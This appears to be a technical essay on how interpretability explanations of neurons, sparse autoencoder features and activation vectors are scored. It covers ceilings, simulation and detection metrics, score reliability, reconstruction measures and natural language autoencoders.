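One possible ceiling is the best score achieved by a human-written explanation. This is a useful yardstick for automatic methods because it shows what skilled people can achieve in a given time, but a better explanation can exceed it. If the best human description of a neuron scores 0.5 because its writer overlooked a second pattern, a program that finds the pattern might score 0.7, or 140% of the ceiling. Human scores are also affected by any unreliability in the automated scoring. For neurons that nobody can describe, the ceiling would be close to zero, and dividing by it would be as risky as dividing by the noise ceiling of a brain cell that barely responds.

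Another candidate is the simulator's own limit, since a simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation. Researchers could measure this limit by inventing neurons with known rules and giving the simulator the exact rule for each. A simulator would probably do very well on "fires on the word 'stop'" and badly on "fires on every seventh token", if it miscounts tokens. Both explanations are complete, so the limit depends on the rule. Nobody knows a real neuron's rule, so researchers cannot tell which limit applies to it. The limit would also change with every new simulator, even if the network stayed the same.

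A third candidate comes from neuroscience, where some researchers estimate ceilings from other people's brains. For artificial networks, this means training several from different random seeds, which fix details such as the starting weights, and testing how well the activations of one predict those of another. This measures how much of a network's activity any network with the same design and training would share.

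Suppose a second network predicts 80% of the variance in the first. That 80% would be a sensible target for a general account of what such networks learn, but it is not an upper limit for an explanation of the first network in particular. An explanation that also covers the first network's peculiarities can score above 80%, and it should get credit for doing so, because one of those peculiarities may be a fault.

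Researchers have also compared explanations across seeds by training several SAEs on the same network, but the results depend heavily on how they do it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts two features as a match if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. By that measure, SAEs with 16,384 features and different starting weights shared about 20% of their features after training on 200 million activations, and the share was still rising. When two SAEs had the same starting weights but were trained on the data in a different order, their overlap fell during training, to 30%.

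Agreement between seeds also depends on whether we compare individual features or the subspaces they span. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that rarely reappear under a new seed still span much the same space as their replacements. In two dimensions, for example, one SAE might use a horizontal and a vertical direction while another uses the two diagonals. No feature in one SAE has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature in the other, so none of them match, but both SAEs span the same plane.

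### The best score at a fixed length

A more principled ceiling would be the best score that any explanation of a given length could reach. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure length as the number of bits needed to send someone an activation vector. For an SAE with D features, of which L₀ are active at a time,

length ≈ L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for the strength of one active feature and log₂ D is the number needed to name it. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token, and explains 93% of the variance. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation vector directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible 128-token text needs only one active feature, but naming it takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper's figure is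 13,993, because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.)

They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The shortest descriptions used features that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with fewer active features learned something close to whole digits, and SAEs with more active features learned small fragments. At least in this simple case, the shortest description was also the one a person would find most natural. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same test to DINOv3, an image model. At a fixed error, groups of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions.

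Nobody can calculate the true optimum, however. Researchers can only find the best score among the methods they have tried, and a later method may beat it. The description length also depends on what they count. The formula leaves out the dictionary, on the grounds that one dictionary serves for any number of tokens, but a dictionary with an entry for every possible text would be larger than any dataset. A short description also doesn't always help people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no clearer.

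ARC's surprise accounting combines length and accuracy by adding the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once someone has it. In ARC's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates takes eight inputs and returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and raises the chance of TRUE to three in four, which cuts the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Stating it takes 23 bits and removes all the remaining surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

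This method has a natural stopping point. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for testing explanations, ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. ARC's explanation of a network with 10 parameters had a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimisation used. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but it has failed to explain one with 432. If a network has memorised facts and nothing shorter explains it, a lookup table is a good enough explanation.

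The method still has serious gaps as a ceiling for the scores in this field. It explains a single number, the network's overall accuracy, not the network's activations. Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went into a real network, only that the number cannot exceed the size of its weights. The totals also depend on the initial assumptions. For example, noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit to the total only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely.

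### Vaintrob's scale of precision

The interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob argues that people can interpret a network only at some scale of precision. *Dmitry's Koan* starts with an explanation that is clearly too coarse, an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from counts of sequences of up to three or four tokens. This model accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. If the losses were 11 for the untrained network, 4 for the n-gram model and 2 for Llama, the n-gram model would recover 7/9, or 78%, of the difference. Nobody would accept it as an explanation of Llama, because even GPT-1, a far smaller and older model, predicts text better.

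At the other extreme, an explanation would have to cover every accident of training. Vaintrob lists four sources of them:

- The data contain errors and irrelevant detail, such as a blurred photograph or a writer's passing mood.
- The training set is a finite sample, and another sample would have produced a slightly different network.
- Training depends on arbitrary choices, including the starting weights, the order of the data and the size of each step.
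- Networks can often only approximate the function they have learned. One built from ReLUs, for instance, has to imitate a smooth curve with straight pieces.

This noise differs from the kind neuroscientists deal with. By the end of training, all of it is part of the weights, so the network reproduces it exactly on every run. It therefore counts as signal under the reliability formula, although a sensible explanation would leave much of it out.

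Testing on held-out text removes only some of the effect of memorisation. Vaintrob gives the example of a quotation from obscure fan fiction that appears on a few dozen websites. The quotation is in both the training and the test data, so memorising it improves the test score. An explanation that ignored it would lose a little accuracy without being a worse explanation.

He proposes setting the scale by comparing the model with weaker versions of itself. He doubts that earlier training checkpoints are the right choice, because networks often learn narrow behaviours before general ones. Instead, he would start from the trained weights and repeatedly adjust them, combining steps that reduce the loss with random noise. This produces networks close to the original but with a chosen, higher loss. Behaviours that need a lot of information and improve the loss only slightly should disappear first.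 He suggests raising the loss by the gap between the model and a much stronger one. If the model has a loss of 2.0 and the best available model has a loss of 1.7, researchers would weaken the first model to a loss of about 2.3 and treat the behaviours that survive as the part worth explaining.

Vaintrob acknowledges that fine-tuning changes a model's loss in unpredictable ways, that trivial rescaling of its outputs can change the loss too, and that there may be better measures of precision. One reader replied that the method seems to assume that circuits improve gradually. Some abilities may appear only above a certain size, and a weakened model might lack them. The method could also discard a rare but dangerous behaviour along with the fan fiction, which is a drawback for safety.

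### Accuracy among other virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat accuracy as one of more than a dozen explanatory virtues, qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of their reasons is that two teams studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and reached contradictory explanations that both seemed valid. Researchers need other criteria when accuracy doesn't decide between explanations.

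Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and define many of them mathematically. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data its writer already had, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new data. Simplicity can mean few parts, a short description or a short program. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its log accuracy minus its complexity. This criterion counts against explanations that have been patched to fit each awkward result. A unifying explanation accounts for many observations together, and a nomological one appeals to general laws. Accuracy and simplicity can conflict, and they suggest looking for the best available trade-offs between the two.

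Held-out simulation scores and FVE measure what they call fruitfulness, which they rank among the three most important virtues, along with simplicity and being hard to vary. Their only disagreement with someone who puts predictive accuracy first is whether a simpler explanation can make up for worse predictions.

One argument for keeping accuracy first is that researchers know how to measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call the right measure of simplicity an open question, and existing measures, such as the number of active features and the description length in bits, can disagree. Suppose two independent features are each active half of the time. An SAE that represents them separately has one active feature on average and needs 2 bits per input. If it instead uses three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", the average number of active features falls to 0.75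 but the description length grows to 2.4 bits.

A deeper argument against preferring simple explanations is that a network may not be simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that people can understand what networks learn, but they call this a conjecture. If it is false for some network, a preference for simplicity will lead researchers to a neat explanation that is wrong. It seems safer to use simplicity only to choose between explanations that predict about equally well. When a longer explanation predicts better, researchers can report both, for example an FVE of 0.60 from one sentence and 0.75 from a page. Readers can then decide, without a ceiling, whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra length.

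## Predicting the activity of single neurons and features from a written description

Researchers have scored more explanations of single neurons and features than of anything else inside a network. These explanations describe in a sentence or two when the neuron or feature activates. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established the approach in 2023. Most later work has either put such explanations through harder tests or tested the scores themselves.

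### OpenAI's experiment of 2023

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL from texts on which the neuron fired strongly, and then to simulate the neuron's activations on other text. Each neuron's score is the correlation between its simulated and real activations. Most scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the published data, reports an average of 0.15 and about 1,000 neurons above 0.8. The best linear rescaling of the predictions explains about 2% of the variance in a neuron's real activations at a score of 0.15, and 64% at 0.8. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting, and noticed many interesting ones that GPT-4 had failed to explain well. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

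OpenAI also hired contractors to write explanations, which scored higher than GPT-4's but still low. The low scores may have been partly due to the simulator, since larger simulators did better but, as Atkinson and Feucht report, still fell short of human performance. The researchers also worried that an explanation might score well by including hints that GPT-4 could use but a human reader wouldn't understand. When they asked people to compare explanations, people preferred the ones with higher scores.

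Scores depended heavily on the choice of test text. Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain few activations to predict. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which are hard to cover in one sentence. The team therefore reported a second, higher score on a mixture of random texts and the texts with the strongest activations (top-and-random sampling).

The two scores can be far apart. Suppose that in 100,000 tokens a neuron fires once at strength 10, on "don't stop", and 20 times at strength 4, on the names of rivers. The explanation mentions only "don't stop", and the simulator applies it perfectly. The correlation over all 100,000 tokens is 0.49. If the strongest texts all contain "don't stop" and the few random ones mention no rivers, the top-and-random score is 1, but it describes only the neuron's strongest activations.

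Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in activation space that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to raise the score, and repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that the low scores were partly due to choosing neurons as the units to explain. Researchers have since largely moved to SAE features.

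### Testing the explanations that scored best

Huang and colleagues examined 300 of OpenAI's best neuron explanations, drawn at random from the 1,700 or so that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

Such a claim can fail in two ways, so they built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The explanation is wrong about any of these sentences on which the neuron does not fire. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fires, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

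On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the passages on which the neurons fired (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, whose explanation was four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

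When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0 rather than 0.56, so the explanations did contain information about their neurons. They also trained a probe to detect the described concept from several neurons at once. F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose explanations resembled the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer. A concept can evidently be read from almost any small group of neurons, which makes it harder to say that a particular neuron represents it.

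Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the OpenAI score and F1 was −0.1. This is only limited evidence against the score, because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over so narrow a range are usually weak. The test was also stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. It counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI's correlation-based score gives most weight to strong activations, which were the ones GPT-4 had seen. Even so, someone who used an explanation with a score above 0.8 to find every text that activates a neuron would have missed half of them.

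### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator must produce a number for every token. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI introduced tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and several texts, and decides which texts contain the feature. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the explanation describes. If a neuron fires on "stop" in "We don't stop for lunch" but the explanation points to "don't", fuzzing can reveal the mistake, while detection can't because both words are in the same text.

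Researchers usually score the answers by AUC, the probability that an activating text gets a higher rating than a non-activating one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For yes-or-no answers, AUC is the average of the share of activating texts that the model accepts and the share of non-activating texts that it rejects.

All these tests favour recall over precision. For example, "the word 'stop'" is too broad an explanation for the "don't stop" neuron. Yet in a detection test with ten activating texts and ten random ones, a model using this explanation classifies all twenty correctly, because the activating texts all contain "stop" and a random text is unlikely to. The explanation gets a perfect AUC, just as it would get a high top-and-random simulation score. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision and expects the problem to worsen in larger SAEs, whose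 features are rarer and more specific.

Precision is easier to test by having a language model write new texts that fit the explanation and counting how many activate the feature. A model given the explanation "the word 'stop'" would soon write about a bus stop. But it might never write "won't stop", in which case the test would not measure the neuron's response to that phrase.

In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), Oikarinen and colleagues report that most studies with human raters also check only whether an explanation matches the inputs with the highest activations. They show that this is mathematically the same as measuring recall alone.

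### Sanity checks on the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics with two checks that both start with the correct set of inputs for a neuron. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the set, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the set by adding random inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score in both cases.

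Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs. The scores would be:

| Metric | Correct explanation | Covers only half | Covers twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUC with yes-or-no answers | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The over-broad explanation barely lowers AUC because the 100 wrong inputs are a tiny fraction of the 99,900 on which the neuron is silent. More generally, Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of the failing metrics work well for neurons that fire on more than a tenth of inputs but break down for those that fire rarely. SAEs are trained specifically to produce features that fire rarely.

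They ran the checks on real neurons from vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to fall by at least 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only five did:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity
- F1
- intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in either
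- AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall

The metrics that failed included recall, AUC, accuracy, and correlation with top-and-random sampling. In the extra-labels test, correlation with top-and-random sampling fell for only 60% of real neurons, while correlation on a uniform sample fell for over 99%. The weakness of the OpenAI scores therefore came from the choice of texts, not the use of correlation.

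Oikarinen and colleagues also tested metrics on neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents one labelled class. They used each metric to score every combination of neuron and explanation, then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, AUC 0.77, recall 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

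Passing the two checks is a minimum requirement. Uniform sampling brings back the problem that top-and-random sampling was meant to solve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens, some about Socrates and others about Los Angeles. A modest random sample would probably contain no tokens of either kind. An explanation that mentioned only Socrates would then look perfect on a yes-or-no test, because "does not fire" would be the right answer every time. Predicting strengths on a fixed scale is also a weak test when the strongest activation is 100 and nearly all others are below 10, because ten equal intervals put almost everything in the lowest one.

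Zhang and Wang instead show a language model three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's own range of activations, and ask it to rank them using only the explanation. A random guess is right one time in six. To compare this test with other scoring methods, they created 80 artificial features and, for each, a wrong explanation that swapped the middle and high activations. The right explanation scored higher for all 80 features on the ranking test, for 67 when the model predicted strengths in ten intervals, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring. The comparison favours the ranking test, since both explanations agree on when the feature fires and yes-or-no scoring can barely tell them apart. But it does show that a good detection or fuzzing score reveals little about whether an explanation gets the strengths right.

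They then applied the ranking test to over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs. The language model got the full order right about 64% of the time for most features, but only 62% for the quarter that contributed most to the total activation. The gap is small but appeared in about two-thirds of the SAEs. A plain average over features gives no extra weight to those that contribute most.

### How well the scores repeat

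A score is useful only if a second measurement gives roughly the same result. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable scores are for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a language model judges which texts express the described concept, and the score is higher if those texts have the strongest activations.

They used SAEs from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per experiment. Each experiment changed one thing and held the rest fixed:

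- the test corpus (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of example texts, with five draws of ten texts from the 100 on which each feature fired most strongly
- the model that wrote the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation
- the design of the SAE, with three designs per language model

For the first four, they calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the variance between features divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within a feature when the conditions change. They call reliability below 0.5 poor. In each cell below, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

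| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Test corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation scores were stable when explanations were paraphrased, so the simulator was responding to an explanation's meaning. But the scores' reliability across different draws of example texts was essentially zero. On Pythia-160M, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as expected by chance.

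Differences in the explanations don't account for this. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

Some dependence on the corpus is legitimate, because a feature for computer code rarely activates on Wikipedia text. But simulation scores also differed between the two collections of general web text, whose top-ten lists overlapped less than expected by chance.

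SAE design mattered far less than these choices. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the paper's main text attributes 59% of the variance to the random draw and under 7% to SAE design, while a table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%. The table's percentages add up to about 100% across the five things that changed, so they are shares of the variance from those sources and exclude differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues call the estimates approximate, but both pairs of numbers support the same conclusion. If two papers report different average scores for two SAE designs, the difference may come from sampling different texts.

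The average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. The highest and lowest differ by about 2.7 standard deviations, while the largest difference between two SAE designs on Pythia-160M, measured in the same way, was 0.44 standard deviations.

Each of these averages covers roughly 240 features, so independent random draws should have produced averages within a few hundredths of each other. The larger differences suggest that some shared factor raised or lowered the scores of many features together. For example, each draw may have selected the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 texts, perhaps mostly from near the top. The reliability formula counts such a shift as noise. Removing it would raise the reliability for simulation only to about 0.12, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads.

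Two details of the set-up limit how far the result extends. First, the paper describes simulation as predicting a value for every token, but its published prompt asks for one number per text. Each correlation may therefore rest on few values, and with 20 texts, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.2. OpenAI's version, which predicts a value for every token, may be more stable. Second, the draws came from the 100 strongest texts, whereas the corpus experiment used the ten strongest and had an average simulation score of 0.71 on the same corpus. Using the ten strongest texts instead of drawing ten from the top 100 changed the average more than any improvement in explanations is likely to.

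### A ceiling on the scores themselves

An artificial network's activations have practically no measurement noise, but the scores of explanations do, so the formulas for noisy brain recordings apply to those scores. Detection scores from a single draw on Pythia-160M have a reliability of 0.18, so even a perfect measure of explanation quality could not be expected to correlate with them above 0.42, the square root of that reliability. The limit would be 0.59 for fuzzing, which has a reliability of 0.35, and close to zero for simulation. A weak correlation between two tests of explanations, such as the −0.1 that Huang and colleagues found, may partly reflect noise in the scores.

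Averaging over several draws raises the ceiling. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes that errors in different draws are independent, detection would need 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75, and fuzzing would need six. For simulation, the measured reliability is too close to zero for the formula to give a useful answer. Averaging does not reduce errors that every draw shares. For example, if no draw includes a bus stop, 14 draws are no better than one at exposing the flaw in the explanation "the word 'stop'".

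Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws before comparing SAEs, and treating the results with caution if the reliability is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask papers to report the corpus, how the examples were selected, the number of draws and the explainer model. They did not vary the scoring model, which is another possible source of disagreement.

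### Trained explainers

OpenAI used a general-purpose model to write explanations, but researchers have since trained models specifically for the task. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe SAE features of its own activations. The explainer receives a feature's direction, inserted where the vector for an input word would normally go, and answers a question about what activates the feature. It never sees the texts on which the feature fires. The training answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of machine-written feature descriptions.

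They tested the explainers on 1,550 features that they had kept out of training, with a simulator also trained for the purpose. The average correlations were:

| Source of the description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a method that updates few parameters | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fully trained | 0.45 |
| Neuronpedia's own description | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the same data | 0.41 |
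| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 0.36 |
| Description of the most similar feature in the training set | 0.34 |

The last row is a demanding baseline. Copying the description of the nearest known feature would score 0.34, so the trained explainer's gain over this baseline is about 0.12. The explainer also did slightly better than the descriptions it was trained on, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in those descriptions. Training can average out such errors if they are not systematic.

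Li and colleagues see the advantage over Qwen3-8B as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. The similarity of activations seems to matter most. The earlier Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.40, which rose to 0.45 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format.

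The explainers also had to describe whole activation vectors, a type of input they had not seen in training. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.50 on these, compared with 0.39 for copying the nearest description and 0.21 for Qwen3-8B.

OpenAI's score of 0.15 is for neurons in GPT-2 XL, while the score of 0.46 is for SAE features in a different model, with another simulator and other test texts, so the rise does not mean that explanations became three times better. Van der Ben and colleagues obtained averages of around 0.7 on the strongest texts, but their experiments also show that such scores depend heavily on the sample. Comparisons within one study, on the same features and texts, are safer. In EleutherAI's *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), for example, several models explained 350 features, one of the researchers explained 35 by hand, and a random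 explanation served as the floor. Larger models wrote better explanations. The human average is less certain because it covers so few features.

### How the network uses the component

Even a perfect, fully repeatable simulation score would show only when a component activates. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations suggested.

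Bills and colleagues had proposed a score that comes closer to testing this. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. The score compares this change with the one caused by fixing the neuron at its average value:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

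A score of 1 means that the simulated activations left the predictions unchanged, and 0 means that they were no better than the average. Because this score took a lot of compute, the team mostly relied on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. The ablation score tests only whether the simulated activations are accurate enough where they affect the output. It doesn't test any claim about what the effect is, because the explanation doesn't include one.

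Zhang and Wang found two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M that fire on different words but have nearly the same effect on the model's output. One fires on the definite article "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the features fired 316 and 57 times, and only seven times together. The researchers then added each feature's direction to the model's activations in places where neither feature was active. Both additions made the model more likely to produce the word "aim", by similar amounts, and the overall patterns of change in its output were almost the same. Accurate descriptions of when these features fire would have little in common and would not reveal that their effects are so similar.

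*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains language models to describe SAE features. It scores each description on how well it identifies the inputs that activate the feature and, separately, on how well it reflects the feature's effect on the model's output.

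## Rebuilding activations and model loss from an explanation

One way to test an explanation of a whole activation vector is to rebuild the vector from it and measure how close the result is to the original. This is more demanding than judging descriptions of single neurons or features, because good descriptions of these don't show how much of a network's activity they cover together. The explanation is a short list of active features and their strengths for an SAE, and a few paragraphs of English for a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

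### How much of an activation an SAE rebuilds

The usual score for an SAE's reconstructions is FVE, but researchers calculate it in two ways. Let xᵢ be the real activation vectors, x̂ᵢ the reconstructions and x̄ the average activation vector. Then

pooled FVE = 1 − Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

averaged FVE = 1 − mean of (‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

Suppose one vector has a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 10, while another has a squared distance of 4 and a squared error of 2. The pooled FVE is 1 − 12/104, or 0.88. The averaged FVE is 1 − (0.10 + 0.50)/2, or 0.70, because it gives the poorly reconstructed second vector the same weight as the first.

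The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim drew attention to the discrepancy. He prefers the pooled version but found the averaged one in two SAE software packages, SAELens and SAEBench. The discrepancy came up in a comparison of SAEs with K-means clustering, a much cruder method that sorts vectors into groups and replaces each vector with its group's average. With 4,096 groups in one layer of the small model Pythia-70M, the same clustering scored 0.80 by one calculation and 0.72 by another.

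Clustering is also a useful baseline. In Heimersheim's tests on two layers, it explained between 72% and 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, though better SAEs often exceed 90%. An FVE of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that activations are sums of a few features, because clustering can do equally well without assuming this.

A high FVE can also come almost entirely from one direction. Language models produce extremely large values at a few tokens and in a few positions of the activation vector. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B rebuilt this direction almost perfectly and explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Those directions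 hold only about 0.11% of the total variance, so this error lowers the FVE by 0.04 percentage points.

Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% for the other models they tested. Reporting the FVE for the other directions separately would be a simpler safeguard.

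SAEs may also have a ceiling of their own. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts an SAE's error on GPT-4 from the size of its dictionary and the number k of features active at a time. The formula includes a term that stays the same however large the dictionary becomes:

remaining error = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln k)

For k = 128 this is 0.18, so FVE would level off at about 0.82. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that an SAE cannot represent efficiently. This limit is an extrapolation and applies only to this type of SAE, so a different kind of explanation might reach a higher FVE.

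Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would learn the same features if it were retrained with a different random seed. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that when training compute is limited, reconstruction error can stop improving while SAEs trained from different seeds still have features hardly more alike than random directions.

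### Why loss recovered looks so good

FVE weights each direction by its variance, whether or not the later layers use that direction. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs of different designs could have the same squared error but raise the model's loss by different amounts. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the model and report loss recovered.

Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.0, that the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.3, and that setting the layer's activations to zero raises it to 8.0. Then

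loss recovered = (8.0 − 2.3) / (8.0 − 2.0) = 0.95

The score is this high mainly because zeroing a layer raises the loss so much. Even an SAE that raised the loss to 2.6 would score 0.90.

The increase of 0.3 in loss looks larger when expressed as training compute. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss of models of this type by 0.25, going from 2.3 to 2.0 takes 10^(0.3/0.25), or about 16 times as much compute. With the SAE in place, the model therefore predicts text only as well as one trained with about 6% of its compute.

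Gao and colleagues proposed this conversion in 2024 as a more natural measure than loss recovered, and used it to calculate the figure of 10% of GPT-4's compute for their largest SAE. The conversion requires a series of similar models with known training compute, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 but most researchers lack. The result also depends on how strong the model is, because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. The same increase in loss therefore usually corresponds to a larger share of a stronger model's training compute.

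The older measure is still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports loss recovered relative to zeroed activations. Delisle and Tan instead report the increase in loss itself, which they reduced by up to 44% through their treatment of the dominant direction. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) treated the 10% figure as a sign of how much SAEs reduce performance, and narrowed the gap by adjusting the language model to suit the SAE. This makes the combined system more accurate, but the SAE then explains a slightly different model from the original.

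### How a natural language autoencoder works

An SAE's features still need descriptions, with all the problems of testing those. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced NLAs in May 2026 to skip this step by making the explanation itself a piece of text. The independent researcher Slava Chalnev had arrived at a closely related design separately. An NLA processes an activation in three steps:

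1. The target model reads a text, and researchers take its activation vector h at one token. For the main tests on Claude models, they used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale h to a length of 1, which stops a few very large vectors from dominating the score.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt with h in the place where the vector for a word would normally go. It then writes an explanation, usually four or five short passages for Claude models.
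3. The reconstructor, another copy of the model that ends at the layer h came from, reads only the explanation. A learned linear map and offset turn its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ.

Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the score is the pooled FVE. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards an explanation more the closer ĥ is to h.

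This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. If both parts start as plain copies of the model, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore have Claude read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, then train both parts on these guesses. This warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as FVE rose.

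### Do the explanations become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five situations where they could anticipate what an activation would contain. Performance improved on all five tests as FVE rose during training, though some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor guide when comparing NLAs for different models.

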